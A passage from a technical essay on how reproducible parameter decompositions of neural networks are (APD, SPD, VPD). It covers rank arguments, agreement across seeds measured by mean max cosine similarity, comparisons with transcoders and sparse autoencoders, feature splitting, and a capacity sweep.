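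$$P_i = W_{\text{out}}\, h_i v_i^\top, \qquad v_i^\top h_i = 1.$$

If 100 such pieces add up to $W_{\text{out}}$, and different neuron activations always give different outputs, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{100} h_i v_i^\top = I_{50}.$$

The diagonal entries on the two sides have different sums. Each term on the left contributes $v_i^\top h_i = 1$, for a total of 100, but the diagonal of the identity matrix on the right sums to only 50, so no such set of pieces exists. This argument doesn't strictly rule out APD's components, which could have higher rank and were only approximately correct. The input matrix doesn't have this problem because its 100 features have linearly independent directions in the 1,000-dimensional space, so each piece can respond to one feature and not the others.

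Choosing between 100 parts and 50 therefore changes more than how finely we describe the matrix. Choosing between 50 pieces and one component is different, since both describe exactly the same weights. In the idealised theory behind APD, Braun and colleagues offer a way to choose, by counting the bits needed to specify the active components on each input. With 100 components to choose from, naming one takes about 6.6 bits. If 50 pieces are always active together, treating them as one component means naming 49 fewer, which saves about 325 bits per input.

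When pieces are only sometimes active together, however, the decomposition depends on $\alpha$, the number of bits used to specify each piece's strength. A high value favors many rank-one components, and at zero the whole network becomes one component. Braun and colleagues describe $\alpha$ as controlling the resolution of the decomposition. Two people who chose different values would therefore get different components even with an ideal optimizer.

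### Deeper networks and random seeds

Braun and colleagues tested APD on mechanisms that span more than one layer, using a two-layer network whose weights they had written by hand so that they knew the mechanisms. The network computed four trigonometric functions, with ten neurons for each, and an on/off input for each function determined whether it was included in the output. APD recovered the four mechanisms approximately, but put some of the weights in the wrong component. This was the best example from many runs, and small changes in hyperparameters caused large differences in the results. They suspect that a hand-written network is harder to decompose than a trained one. The SPD paper has no results for this network.

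Both papers study a version of the 100-function network that divides its 50 neurons equally between two layers. APD found components that spanned both layers, but more of them handled two functions than in the one-layer case. SPD found 100 input mechanisms spread over the two layers, plus a single rank-50 output component that also spanned both. Bushnaq and colleagues got the corresponding result with SPD on a three-layer network with 102 functions and 51 neurons, whereas APD had worked poorly on networks deeper than two layers.

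These results depend on the random seed, unlike those for the toy model of superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues note this in one sentence, suggest unlucky starting values as a possible cause, and leave it to future work. They don't report how many seeds they tried, how many failed, or what the failures looked like. No one seems to have measured this since. Vigouroux and Sharkey's experiments with compressed computation use only the one-layer network.

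Without the final losses, one can't tell why the result depends on the seed. If the failed runs finish with a higher total loss than the successful ones, the optimiser got stuck, perhaps because of unlucky starting values, and one could repeat the decomposition several times and keep the best run. If they finish with the same loss, the objective does not determine a unique decomposition, and more runs would not help.

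There are other signs that these runs were less clean. In the two-layer network, the pieces' neuron contributions were systematically a little too large, which Bushnaq and colleagues could not explain. According to the accompanying run log, *SPD paper report*, many causal importances in the three-layer network were slightly above zero even though their pieces had little influence. Two seeds could therefore appear to use different numbers of pieces just because some importances fell on different sides of zero. Later versions of the code count a piece as active only if its importance is above a higher threshold, such as 0.1.

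Small transformers are harder to check. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, the network had to find an earlier copy of a marker token and output the token that followed it. SPD used one subcomponent in each of five attention matrices and 11 in the sixth, which carries the identity of the token to copy. The authors think this matrix needs a higher rank because it has to distinguish 128 tokens. But the expected circuit specifies only which positions must exchange information, so we can't use it to check whether SPD found the right number of subcomponents or the right ones. The paper reports no comparison between seeds, which would have been useful. The decomposed model's final predictions were almost identical to the original's, with a divergence of 0.0001, but its attention pattern in the first layer was much further off, at 0.385, so closely matching outputs did not guarantee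 the same internal computation.

Vigouroux and Sharkey tested what happens when a network has two mechanisms for the same job. They trained a toy transformer with two attention layers to copy a number, randomly switching off one layer or the other so that each learned to do the copying alone. They then looked for subcomponents that mattered when only the active subcomponents were present but not in the full network, which indicates a duplicate among the discarded weights. They found many, so the decomposition had missed much of the redundant machinery. A penalty on the number of active subcomponents would be expected to cause this, because one copy is enough to reproduce the output. If the two copies need equally many subcomponents, the penalty is the same whichever one a run keeps, and the seed could determine which it is, though Vigouroux and Sharkey don't report whether it did.

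## How similar two decompositions of a language model are

Nobody knows a language model's mechanisms in advance, so researchers can't check a decomposition against a known answer. They can instead decompose the same model several times and see whether the results agree. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD on their 67-million-parameter model from five random seeds, keeping all other settings as in the main run. Each run processed about 13 billion tokens. For comparison, they also trained four kinds of transcoder on the same model, from five seeds each.

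### Mean max cosine similarity

Their measure of agreement is the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), which the toy-model experiments used to compare subcomponents with known columns. For two sets of vectors $A$ and $B$, it is

$$\text{MMCS}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\ \max_{b \in B}\ \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

Suppose each set has three vectors, with these cosine similarities:

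| | $b_1 = (1, 0)$ | $b_2 = (0, 1)$ | $b_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $a_1 = (1, 0)$ | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| $a_2 = (0.96, 0.28)$ | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.8 |
| $a_3 = (0.8, 0.6)$ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.96 |

The highest values in the rows are 1, 0.96 and 0.96, so the MMCS from $A$ to $B$ is their mean, 0.97. This overstates the similarity, because $a_1$ and $a_2$ both match $b_1$, and nothing in $A$ is close to $b_2$. The highest values in the columns are 1, 0.6 and 0.96, so the MMCS from $B$ to $A$ is 0.85.

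*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) handles the asymmetry by averaging the two directions. It also uses absolute cosines, which would make sense for parameter decomposition too, because a signed comparison of the write vectors alone would treat two sign-flipped versions of the same subcomponent as opposites.

In describing their measurement, Bushnaq and colleagues mention neither of these choices and give no threshold for counting a subcomponent as alive. The threshold could matter a lot, because about three quarters of the subcomponents were dead at the end of the main run, and there is little reason to expect dead ones to agree between seeds.

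### Results from five seeds

| Objects compared | MMCS between seeds | MMCS before training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VPD write vectors | 0.481 | 0.126 |
| VPD read vectors | 0.516 | 0.130 |
| VPD rank-one matrices | 0.283 | 0.012 |
| VPD grouped components | 0.318 | not given |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on final output | 0.439 | not given |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on final output | 0.347 | not given |
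| Per-layer transcoder, trained on local activations | 0.806 | not given |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on local activations | 0.608 | not given |

The scores are above zero even before training because the measure takes the best match among many candidates. Among 1,024 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.12 with it.

VPD's scores after training are far above this level. The score for the rank-one matrices is about 23 times what it was before training, so the five runs clearly learned something in common from the target model.

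Cosines of 0.48 and 0.52 are also far from agreement. They correspond to angles of around 60 degrees, at which only about a quarter of one vector's squared length lies along the other. The similarity is still not a coincidence, because two random vectors in 768 dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of a right angle.

An average of 0.283 could mean that a minority of subcomponents recur almost exactly and the rest don't, or that every match is mediocre. For sparse autoencoders, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) reports two distinct clusters, one of close matches and one of nearly unrelated pairs. Bushnaq and colleagues give only the averages, but if the best matches average 0.283 and none are negative, at most 40 per cent of them can reach 0.7, the cutoff that Paulo and Belrose use for a shared feature.

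It would also be useful to know the spread of scores across the ten possible pairs of runs, the score for each of the 24 weight matrices, and the final loss of each run. Without the losses, the cause of the disagreement is as unclear as it is in the seed-dependent toy models.

### Why whole subcomponents score lower than their vectors

The rank-one matrices score lower than the vectors partly for a mechanical reason. The cosine similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their vectors:

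$$\cos(uv^\top,\, u'v'^\top) = \cos(u, u')\,\cos(v, v').$$

The cosine similarity of two subcomponents as matrices is the similarity of their write vectors times the similarity of their read vectors, because the sum of the products of matching entries is $\sum_{i,j} u_i v_j u'_i v'_j = (u \cdot u')(v \cdot v')$ and the length of $uv^\top$ is $\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert$. If both vector similarities are 0.9, the matrices have a similarity of 0.81, and if both are 0.5, the matrices have a similarity of only 0.25.

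Multiplying the two averages for the trained runs gives 0.481 × 0.516 = 0.248, somewhat below the observed score of 0.283. Before training, the product is 0.016, above the observed 0.012. The product and the observed score needn't be equal, because one effect raises the score relative to the product and another lowers it.

A subcomponent's write vector and read vector may have their closest matches in two different subcomponents of the other run. The rank-one matrix has to be matched to a single subcomponent, which lowers its score. This is probably why the observed score is below the product before training, when all the vectors are random.

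The other effect appears when some subcomponents recur better than others. Suppose one subcomponent has a similarity of 0.9 for both vectors and another has 0.1 for both. The write and read averages are both 0.5, and their product is 0.25, but the average matrix similarity is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. An observed matrix score above the product therefore suggests that subcomponents with good write matches tend to have good read matches too. Flipped signs could also explain such a score if Bushnaq and colleagues used signed cosines, because the flips would have lowered the scores for the vectors but not for the matrices.

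### Mixing within groups

Harmless mixing among subcomponents that are always active together lowers MMCS, possibly by enough to explain all the VPD scores. If every subcomponent belonged to a group of 15 at right angles to each other, and two runs differed only by random rotations within these groups, the rank-one matrices would score about 0.29 and the vectors about 0.53. These scores are close to the measured values, even though the groups would be identical in both runs.

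The score for grouped components is evidence that mixing is not the whole explanation. VPD's clustering step joins subcomponents that tend to be active together, so mixing within a group should not affect a comparison of whole groups. If mixing were the whole explanation and the clustering had found the right groups, the score should be close to 1. It was 0.318, only slightly above the 0.283 for single subcomponents.

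I would not treat the low score as decisive, because the runs may have found the same mechanisms but grouped them differently. Two components that share half of their subcomponents have a similarity of only 0.5, if the subcomponents are all the same size and at right angles to each other.

### Training on outputs or on activations

The largest differences in the table are between transcoders that differ mainly in their training loss. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders both replace the model's MLPs, but each per-layer transcoder reproduces one MLP, while a unit in a cross-layer transcoder can also contribute to later layers. All of them had dictionaries of about 4,000 units, with 16 active on average, and were trained on 500 million tokens.

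Transcoders are usually trained with a local loss, which compares their output with the MLP's activations. Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders that only had to preserve the model's final predictions, as VPD does. This lowered the score from 0.806 to 0.439 for per-layer transcoders and from 0.608 to 0.347 for cross-layer transcoders. VPD's vectors score slightly higher than either output-trained transcoder, so VPD doesn't seem unusually dependent on the seed for a method trained to preserve the model's predictions.

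Output training leaves more freedom because later layers don't use every direction of the activations. Let $u$ and $n$ be orthogonal unit vectors, where $u$ is a write vector and no later layer reads $n$. Writing along $u + 3n$ instead of $u$ doesn't change the predictions, but the two directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.32. A local loss would penalize the extra $3n$. VPD requires the subcomponents to add up to the weight matrix, but one subcomponent can still contain extra $n$ if another contains correspondingly less.

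Braun, Taylor and colleagues had already seen the same effect in sparse autoencoders in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024). They trained three kinds of autoencoder on GPT-2 small. One was trained to reconstruct the activations at its own layer, one to preserve only the model's final predictions, and one to preserve the predictions and also reconstruct the activations at later layers. The kind trained only to preserve predictions learned quite different features from different seeds, while the other two learned similar ones.

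The version with the additional loss is the most informative because it also trains on the final predictions. It shows that training on the output doesn't have to produce disagreement, provided that something else constrains the route from the autoencoder to the output. The constraint did little harm to performance. The model's cross-entropy rose by 0.125 with about 37 active features, compared with 0.144 with about 28 for the output-only version.

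In the online discussion of that paper, a commenter checked whether the output-only features at least responded to the same tokens across seeds. The tokens overlapped much less than they did for the other versions. Unused output directions can't fully explain the differences between seeds, since they wouldn't affect which tokens activate a feature.

An obvious experiment would be to train VPD with an added loss on the hidden activations, using several seeds. Bushnaq and colleagues trained one run with such a loss, which reduced the hidden-activation error from 0.41 to 0.33, but they report no seed comparison for it. They prefer to leave the loss out because, they argue, perfect reconstruction would include superposition noise that doesn't affect the model's performance. The small reduction in error suggests that VPD's other losses already constrain the activations quite a lot, so the added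 loss might have only a modest effect on seed agreement.

Higher agreement would not necessarily make a decomposition better. In the 2024 experiments, the local autoencoders agreed well across seeds but needed more than twice as many active features as the output-trained ones to preserve the same performance. Singular value decomposition gives the same pieces every time, but hardly anyone takes this as evidence that those pieces are the network's mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues care more about whether a decomposition is faithful to the network than about agreement, and they suspect that many different decompositions may be equally faithful.

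The transcoder scores also depend on dictionary size and training time. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries lowered the overlap between seeds and longer training raised it. Two of their sparse autoencoders with about 33,000 features shared 42 per cent of them, while two with 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. The transcoders in the VPD comparison had small dictionaries, which would tend to raise their scores, but were trained on far less text than VPD, which would tend to lower them. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so the small gap between VPD and the output-trained transcoders doesn't show that one is more reproducible.

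### Better agreement on a narrower task

Vigouroux and Sharkey ran a second seed test on the same language model and got much better agreement. They applied their targeted method to two pieces of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". They decomposed it twice from different seeds.

They matched each live subcomponent to the one in the other run with the most similar rank-one matrix, then compared the pair's two read vectors and two write vectors. This is stricter than matching the read and write vectors separately, because both have to come from the same partner. As a baseline, they replaced one decomposition with untrained random values.

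Vigouroux and Sharkey report strong agreement overall, especially for the read vectors. The write vectors in the query and key matrices were less consistent. These matrices produce two vectors, $q$ and $k$, whose dot product helps determine how much attention one position pays to another. Rotating both vectors by the same rotation $R$ changes nothing:

$$(Rq)\cdot(Rk) = q \cdot k.$$

The two matrices can therefore drift together, away from the directions that the target model uses, and still produce the right attention pattern. Masking should discourage this, because rotating only one matrix causes errors when a masked key matrix is used with the original query matrix. But Vigouroux and Sharkey consistently found weaker agreement in these write vectors, and suspect that some drift remains. They think similar drift probably affects the directions that connect the two MLP matrices.

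The model was also decomposed separately for each of the two code snippets. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint decomposition, 69 had a strong match in at least one of the single-snippet decompositions. So the method can give consistent decompositions when the data change a little, as well as when the seed changes.

However, this is a much easier problem than decomposing the whole model. The two snippets contain only five distinct positions in context, because both begin with "import". The targeted decomposition can also merge subcomponents that always act together on such narrow data. It found 77 live subcomponents, whereas the full VPD decomposition uses 1,708 on the same inputs. Runs with different seeds can therefore differ in far fewer ways, and the result doesn't show that better training would make full decompositions match.

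Vigouroux and Sharkey list incomplete training among the possible reasons for differences between runs, along with drift and the free mixing of pieces. It is worth checking by training full VPD runs for longer. If the runs became more similar, as the autoencoders of Paulo and Belrose did, insufficient training would explain part of the disagreement.

### Tests that would be more informative

A simple improvement is to allow each subcomponent only one partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. In the three-vector example, it pairs $a_1$ with $b_1$, $a_2$ with $b_3$ and $a_3$ with $b_2$, which gives an average similarity of 0.80 instead of 0.97.

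Whether double matches are allowed makes little difference on real sparse autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose found almost the same fraction of shared features with either method. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found an overlap of 0.978 between the sets of features matched by the two methods, where 1 means identical. So double matches probably don't explain much of VPD's score, though the published VPD results don't include this check.

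Paulo and Belrose's rule for counting shared features may be more useful. They count a feature as shared only if its input and output directions, matched separately, both match the same feature in the other run, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. For VPD, a subcomponent would count as shared only if its read and write vectors both matched the same subcomponent in the other run. The fraction of subcomponents that are shared would be easier to interpret than an average cosine.

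#### When the subcomponents are active

Comparing weights doesn't reveal whether two subcomponents are used on the same inputs, and it can be misleading. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) gives an extreme example. It compares adapters, small trainable additions to a frozen network, from different seeds. Their weight changes had a cosine similarity of only 0.026, but the resulting changes in the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.934. The cosine similarity is low largely because, in this adapter design, the seed determines a random subspace that training barely changes. VPD's subcomponents have no such restriction and must add up to the same matrix in every run, so the gap is probably smaller for them.

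A direct way to compare the activity of two subcomponents is to divide the number of positions where both are active by the number where at least one is. If each is active at 100 positions and they share 80, the overlap is 80/120, or 0.67. This measure needs a baseline too, because two unrelated subcomponents that are each active at a random half of the positions will have an overlap of about one third.

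The result also depends on the threshold above which a subcomponent's causal importance counts as active. Computing the cosine similarity between the two subcomponents' lists of causal importances would avoid the need for a threshold. A proposed addition to Goodfire's code, *[TEST PR] Script for CI cosine similarity comparisons* by leesharkey, does this for pairs of SPD runs, but it includes no results.

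#### What they span together

Harmless mixing changes individual vectors but not the subspace they span (the set of all their linear combinations), so one can compare subspaces instead of vectors. In the identity-matrix example, the turned and unturned pieces have a similarity of 0.5, but both pairs span the whole plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations and counted how often each feature recurred. About half recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about a tenth in at most 5 per cent. These unstable features differed between runs but covered mostly the same region of activation space. The main directions they spanned in one run described the unstable features of other runs nearly as well as those of the first run.

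The same could be true of VPD, but a useful test would have to compare fairly small groups of subcomponents. All the live subcomponents of a matrix together must span nearly everything the matrix does, so the subspaces from two decompositions would match even if the decompositions had nothing else in common. Large subspaces also overlap by chance. For example, a random subspace with 60 per cent of the dimensions captures, on average, 60 per cent of a random vector's squared length.

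One could compare two VPD runs by adding up the active subcomponents of a matrix at a single position in each run and comparing the sums. Each matrix has only eight or nine active subcomponents per position on average. Mixing among the active subcomponents wouldn't affect the result, and nobody would have to decide where one component ends and another begins.

#### Swapping parts between runs

To test whether matched subcomponents have the same function, one could replace some of the active subcomponents in one run with their matches from another and measure how much the model's predictions change. Deleting the same subcomponents without replacing them would provide a baseline. Replacing all the active subcomponents wouldn't be informative, because each run's active subcomponents already approximate the model's output by themselves.

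The identity matrix shows how this could separate mixing from real disagreement. Replacing only $e_1e_1^\top$ with $aa^\top$ gives

$$aa^\top + e_2e_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12 & \tfrac12\\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac32\end{pmatrix},$$

which turns the input $(1,0)$ into $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Replacing both pieces restores the identity exactly. If swaps of single VPD subcomponents failed but swaps of small groups worked, the runs would agree about the groups and differ only in how they divided them. If the group swaps failed as well, the disagreement would be harder to dismiss.

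According to Gerasimov and colleagues, a benchmark under review already applies substitution tests to features from different sparse autoencoder runs. No one seems to have published results from substitution tests on parameter decompositions, or from comparisons of their activity or subspaces across seeds. Someone could do all three analyses with the trained vectors and importance networks from the five VPD runs, without training another decomposition.

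## Whether allowing more components splits them

All the runs in the seed comparison allowed the same number of components. Someone decomposing a new network has to choose this number without knowing how many mechanisms the network has, so it matters whether allowing more components gives the same ones plus some unused ones, or splits them into finer ones. In sparse autoencoders, allowing more features mostly splits them.

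### Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders of different sizes and found that one unit in a small autoencoder sometimes became several narrower units in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. For example, one unit was active on base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger autoencoder, three units took its place: one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 text that encodes ordinary characters. If units keep splitting, it's unclear which size to trust, though researchers had hoped that a large enough autoencoder would contain a network's true features.

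In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They used eight autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 units, and inserted units from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these units improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. Others made it worse because they duplicated something already in the smaller dictionary, though they could replace the existing version.

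A second autoencoder was trained on the units of the first to test whether those units were atomic. It often broke them down in a sensible way. For instance, a unit for Einstein became a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

The Einstein unit illustrates a problem slightly different from splitting. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six units, two of which are active for a blue square. A dictionary with nine units can have one for each combination, so only one is active. The sparsity penalty is lower for the nine-unit dictionary, even though the network represents only six things.

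Leask and colleagues conclude that choosing a dictionary size is subjective and recommend trying several. They are unsure whether canonical units exist. Goodfire similarly describes larger autoencoders as accounts of a model at different resolutions. It also notes some success in reducing splitting with newer designs such as Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones.

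### What masking rules out

Parameter decomposition could have the same problem. Consider a mechanism that copies a two-dimensional vector, so that its matrix is the identity, and suppose the inputs point in eight directions, equally often:

$$v_k = \big(\cos\tfrac{k\pi}{8},\ \sin\tfrac{k\pi}{8}\big), \qquad k = 0, \dots, 7.$$

With the pieces $e_1e_1^\top$ and $e_2e_2^\top$, two of these inputs need one piece and the other six need both, for an average of 1.75.

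With more capacity, one could add a full-strength piece $v_kv_k^\top$ for each direction and label it important only for that direction. Each piece copies its own input exactly, so the average falls to 1. This is a small version of the lookup table that the masking losses are meant to exclude.

The eight pieces add up to $4I$, so the Delta component has to be $-3I$ to bring the total back to $I$. On input $v_0$, the causal importances allow the following:

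- keeping only the marked piece gives $v_0$, which is correct;
- keeping everything gives $4v_0 - 3v_0 = v_0$, also correct;
- keeping all eight pieces but removing the Delta component gives $4v_0$;
- keeping the marked piece and the Delta component gives $v_0 - 3v_0 = -2v_0$.

Some masks also change the output's direction. For example, keeping only the pieces for $k = 0, 1, 2, 3$ gives a vector about 2.8 times too long and 26 degrees from the correct direction.

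Random masks would expose the problem as well. The average output over all random masks happens to be exactly $v_0$, because the leftover pieces and the Delta component cancel on average. But the mean squared error is 1, as bad as if the matrix had output nothing. The error grows with the number of pieces:

| Pieces | Their sum | Delta component | Output along $v_0$ under permitted masks | Mean squared error with random masks |
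| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $I$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | $2I$ | $-I$ | 0 to 2 | 0.17 |
| 8 | $4I$ | $-3I$ | −2 to 4 | 1 |
| 16 | $8I$ | $-7I$ | −6 to 8 | 4.67 |

Extra capacity therefore makes this kind of splitting less favorable. In a sparse autoencoder, by contrast, inactive units contribute nothing to the output, so adding more of them does no harm.

The Delta penalty isn't what rules out the eight pieces. It would be large here, but two ordinary subcomponents, $-3e_1e_1^\top$ and $-3e_2e_2^\top$, could replace the Delta component if the importance network labelled them as never needed. The Delta penalty would then be zero, and masking would still produce outputs between $-2v_0$ and $4v_0$.

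Making the pieces weaker would avoid the large remainder, since eight pieces of the form $\tfrac14v_kv_k^\top$ add up to exactly $I$. But on input $v_0$, seven of them contribute to the output (the eighth is orthogonal to $v_0$), so the network needs seven pieces when two would be enough.

Splitting one piece into two half-strength copies doubles the importance-minimality loss for the same reason. Lowering both copies' importances wouldn't help, because the masks could then shrink the output just as they could for the single piece. The frequency-minimality loss also doubles, because each copy is active as often as the original.

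Masking also counts against combined pieces, such as one for blue squares. Suppose the three colors and three shapes have six orthogonal directions, and the matrix copies its input. A combined piece for blue squares reproduces blue plus square by itself. If the masks also leave in the piece for blue circles, the output has 1.5 times the right amount of blue and includes the circle direction at half strength, although the input had no circle. The six separate pieces avoid this error because each responds only to its own direction.

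This reasoning holds only if splitting raises the reconstruction losses by enough to outweigh the reduction in the sparsity losses. With the main run's coefficients, the eight-piece version of the identity would lower the sparsity losses by about 0.0015 if the network used the mechanism at every position. Most of this reduction comes from the frequency-minimality loss. Each reconstruction loss has a coefficient of 0.5, so an increase of about 0.003 in one of them would cancel the reduction. This is a small change, since the reconstruction loss under random masks was 0.24 at the end of the main run. Splitting a mechanism with an even weaker effect on the predictions could still lower the total loss, though an error about such a mechanism would matter little.

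### When narrower pieces are cheaper

Bushnaq and colleagues announced VPD with the claim that it does not suffer from splitting "either in principle or in practice". The "in principle" part needs qualifying, because the frequency-minimality loss is designed to reward some splits. Splitting a piece into $n$ equally common pieces that are never active together lowers this loss by roughly $f\log_2 n$, where $f$ is the fraction of positions on which the original was important. This reduction allows the loss to separate merged circuits, but it also rewards splitting pieces that are not merged circuits.

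Whether the masks block such a split depends on how each part responds to the others' inputs. In the base64 example, three full-strength copies of one piece $P$, for letters, digits and encoded characters, would need a remainder of $-2P$ to sum to $P$. On a letter, the output could be anywhere from −1 to 3 times its correct value, depending on the masks.

Now suppose instead that a piece $uv^\top$ responds to the names of the twelve months and that their activation vectors $x_1, \dots, x_{12}$ are linearly independent. There are then vectors $d_i$ that respond to one month each:

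$$d_i \cdot x_j = \begin{cases}1 & i = j\\ 0 & i \neq j\end{cases} \qquad\text{and}\qquad uv^\top = \sum_{i=1}^{12} u\,d_i^\top,$$

assuming that $v$ gives the same response of 1 to every month and lies in the space that the twelve vectors span. Each of the twelve pieces does nothing on the other months, so removing it there is harmless. The network needs one piece per month in either case, and the frequency-minimality loss prefers twelve narrow pieces to one broad one.

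A person looking at the twelve pieces would probably call this feature splitting, since the pieces all write the same thing. The objective can't distinguish this case from twelve unrelated circuits with the same write vector. In practice, noise would discourage the split. The activations for different months are probably similar, and separating similar vectors requires large $d_i$. These would also react to other words and disturb the output when the masks leave the pieces in.

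In the main run on the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent in the second layer that together direct attention to recent tokens. They are causally important at 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of positions, respectively. Splitting subcomponents this common would reduce the frequency-minimality loss the most, but VPD left both whole. A value subcomponent in the same layer responds to words about time and place as varied as "December", "2002", "South" and "far".

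One key subcomponent responds to the word "it" and another to words such as "it" and "there", and their roles mostly overlap. In the third layer, six subcomponents of a single matrix respond specifically to the first character of an emoticon. They could be a six-dimensional mechanism, six separate computations, or one computation that VPD has split more finely than necessary. The inputs that activate them aren't enough to tell which. It would also help to know whether they are needed on the same emoticons and whether their outputs are similar.

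More capacity doesn't help with the opposite problem, in which several circuits stay together. A commenter on the VPD announcement worried that the circuits people most want to understand, such as those behind deception, might be active on a large share of tokens. The reply was that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer that are all used at every position. In theory, it should separate even very common circuits as long as their use isn't perfectly correlated, because separating them would lower the loss, but the optimiser might not manage to do it.

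### How many pieces a matrix can support

The eight-piece example is an instance of a more general limit. Suppose every subcomponent has some input $x_c$ for which it is the only one needed, and that removing unneeded subcomponents must leave the matrix's own output exactly unchanged. Every other subcomponent then has to output zero on $x_c$:

$$V_c^\top x_c \neq 0, \qquad V_{c'}^\top x_c = 0 \ \text{ for } c' \neq c.$$

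These inputs are linearly independent. If $x_1$ were a linear combination of $x_2, x_3, \dots$, then $V_1$ would give zero on $x_1$, because it gives zero on all the others. But $V_1$ is nonzero on $x_1$. There can therefore be no more of these inputs than the input space has dimensions, so a two-dimensional space can support two such pieces but not eight.

In an online discussion of the SPD paper, people disagreed about whether a limit like this applies to parameter decomposition in practice. One commenter thought the method couldn't split an $n$ by $m$ matrix into more live pieces than the larger of $n$ and $m$, so it couldn't handle a small network working with 500 concepts. One of the developers replied that there was no such limit and that a weight matrix from a tiny language model had given far more live pieces, but described this result as very preliminary. The commenter then accepted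 that the limit might hold only when no nonlinearity follows the matrix.

VPD compares the network's final predictions and tolerates small errors, so an unneeded piece may react slightly to the wrong inputs as long as later layers suppress the effect. A ReLU that sets small leftovers to zero would do this. It would not help with the eight pieces for the identity, because their leftovers were as large as the correct output.

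The commenter also asked about a layer that recognises more word pairs than the activations have dimensions. The developer's first thought was that the matrix that reads the pairs should have one piece per pair. So the method's developers would not count many narrow pieces as splitting if the network processes each case separately.

The language-model results are a weak test of the limit. The 9,972 live subcomponents of the main run average 416 per matrix, while even the smallest matrices have 768 input dimensions. The second layer's query matrix has only 15 live subcomponents and its key matrix has 48. Some of the larger MLP matrices may have more than 768, but the published totals are for whole layers, so they don't show whether any do.

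### The capacity sweep

To see whether VPD splits its pieces in practice, Bushnaq and colleagues ran it on the same language model at four capacities. They counted a subcomponent as alive if it was active at least once per million tokens. All four runs had between 6,500 and 7,000 live subcomponents:

| Capacity relative to the main run | Subcomponents available | Share alive |
| --- | --- | --- |
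| 0.5 | 19,456 | 33–36% |
| 1 | 38,912 | 17–18% |
| 2 | 77,824 | 8–9% |
| 4 | 155,648 | 4–5% |

Sparsity and reconstruction quality also stayed about the same, so the stable count in the larger runs didn't come with a worse fit. By contrast, when Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 units, nearly all the units were alive at both sizes.

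The best evidence that VPD resists splitting is that the number of live pieces changed by less than a tenth when the capacity grew eightfold. The training loss doesn't directly limit that number, because the importance-minimality loss depends on how many pieces are used at each position, not on how many exist. The masking argument explains why the optimiser leaves the spare pieces unused.

Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in every model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD, including toy models and a two-layer model trained on simple stories. However, they show the counts for only one language model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review that repeats the result, notes that parameter decomposition has only been applied to models of up to about 100 million parameters. Open collections of sparse autoencoders exist for models ten to a thousand times as large.

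Even the smallest of the four runs had nearly three times as many subcomponents as it used, so the sweep doesn't test what happens when capacity is scarce. A run with 4,000 subcomponents would have to merge some pieces or leave them out. If it merged related ones, VPD would also describe the network more coarsely when allowed fewer subcomponents, and the number at which the curve flattens would be meaningful.

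#### Two counts for the same run

The sweep's normal-capacity run is the main run. It had 9,972 live subcomponents, where a subcomponent counts as live if its mean causal importance is above one in a million.

The second count is about 3,000 lower than the first, although the two definitions suggest it should be at least as high. A subcomponent's importance is at most 1 at any position. If its mean importance is above one in a million, its importances over a million tokens must add up to more than 1, so it must be above zero at more than one of them. Every subcomponent that passes the first test should therefore also be active at least once per million tokens and be included in the second count.

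The most likely explanation is that the sweep ignored very small importances. A subcomponent with an importance of 0.01 at 1,000 positions in every million has a mean importance of 0.00001, ten times the first threshold. But it is never active, and so counts as dead, if being active requires an importance above 0.1, the cutoff Bushnaq and colleagues use in some other measurements. Different samples of text could also change whether some of the rarest subcomponents count as dead.

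Changing the definition of "alive" changes the count of components by more than 40 per cent, whereas changing the capacity changes it by less than 10 per cent. The published sweep uses only one definition. Thousands of weak components fall between the two counts. It would be worth checking whether they multiply as capacity grows, because a cutoff that excludes them would also miss any splitting among them.

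### Matching pieces across capacities

The pieces could change even if their number stays the same. For an identity matrix whose two dimensions are always in use, every run would find two pieces, but each run could find a different pair. Some pieces could also split while others merge, although it is very unlikely that these changes would cancel out at all four capacities.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore compared the pieces directly. For each live unit in one transcoder, they counted the live units in another transcoder whose output vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with its own. A unit with more than one match has probably split. For VPD, they did the same with the write vectors of the matrix that produces each MLP's output.

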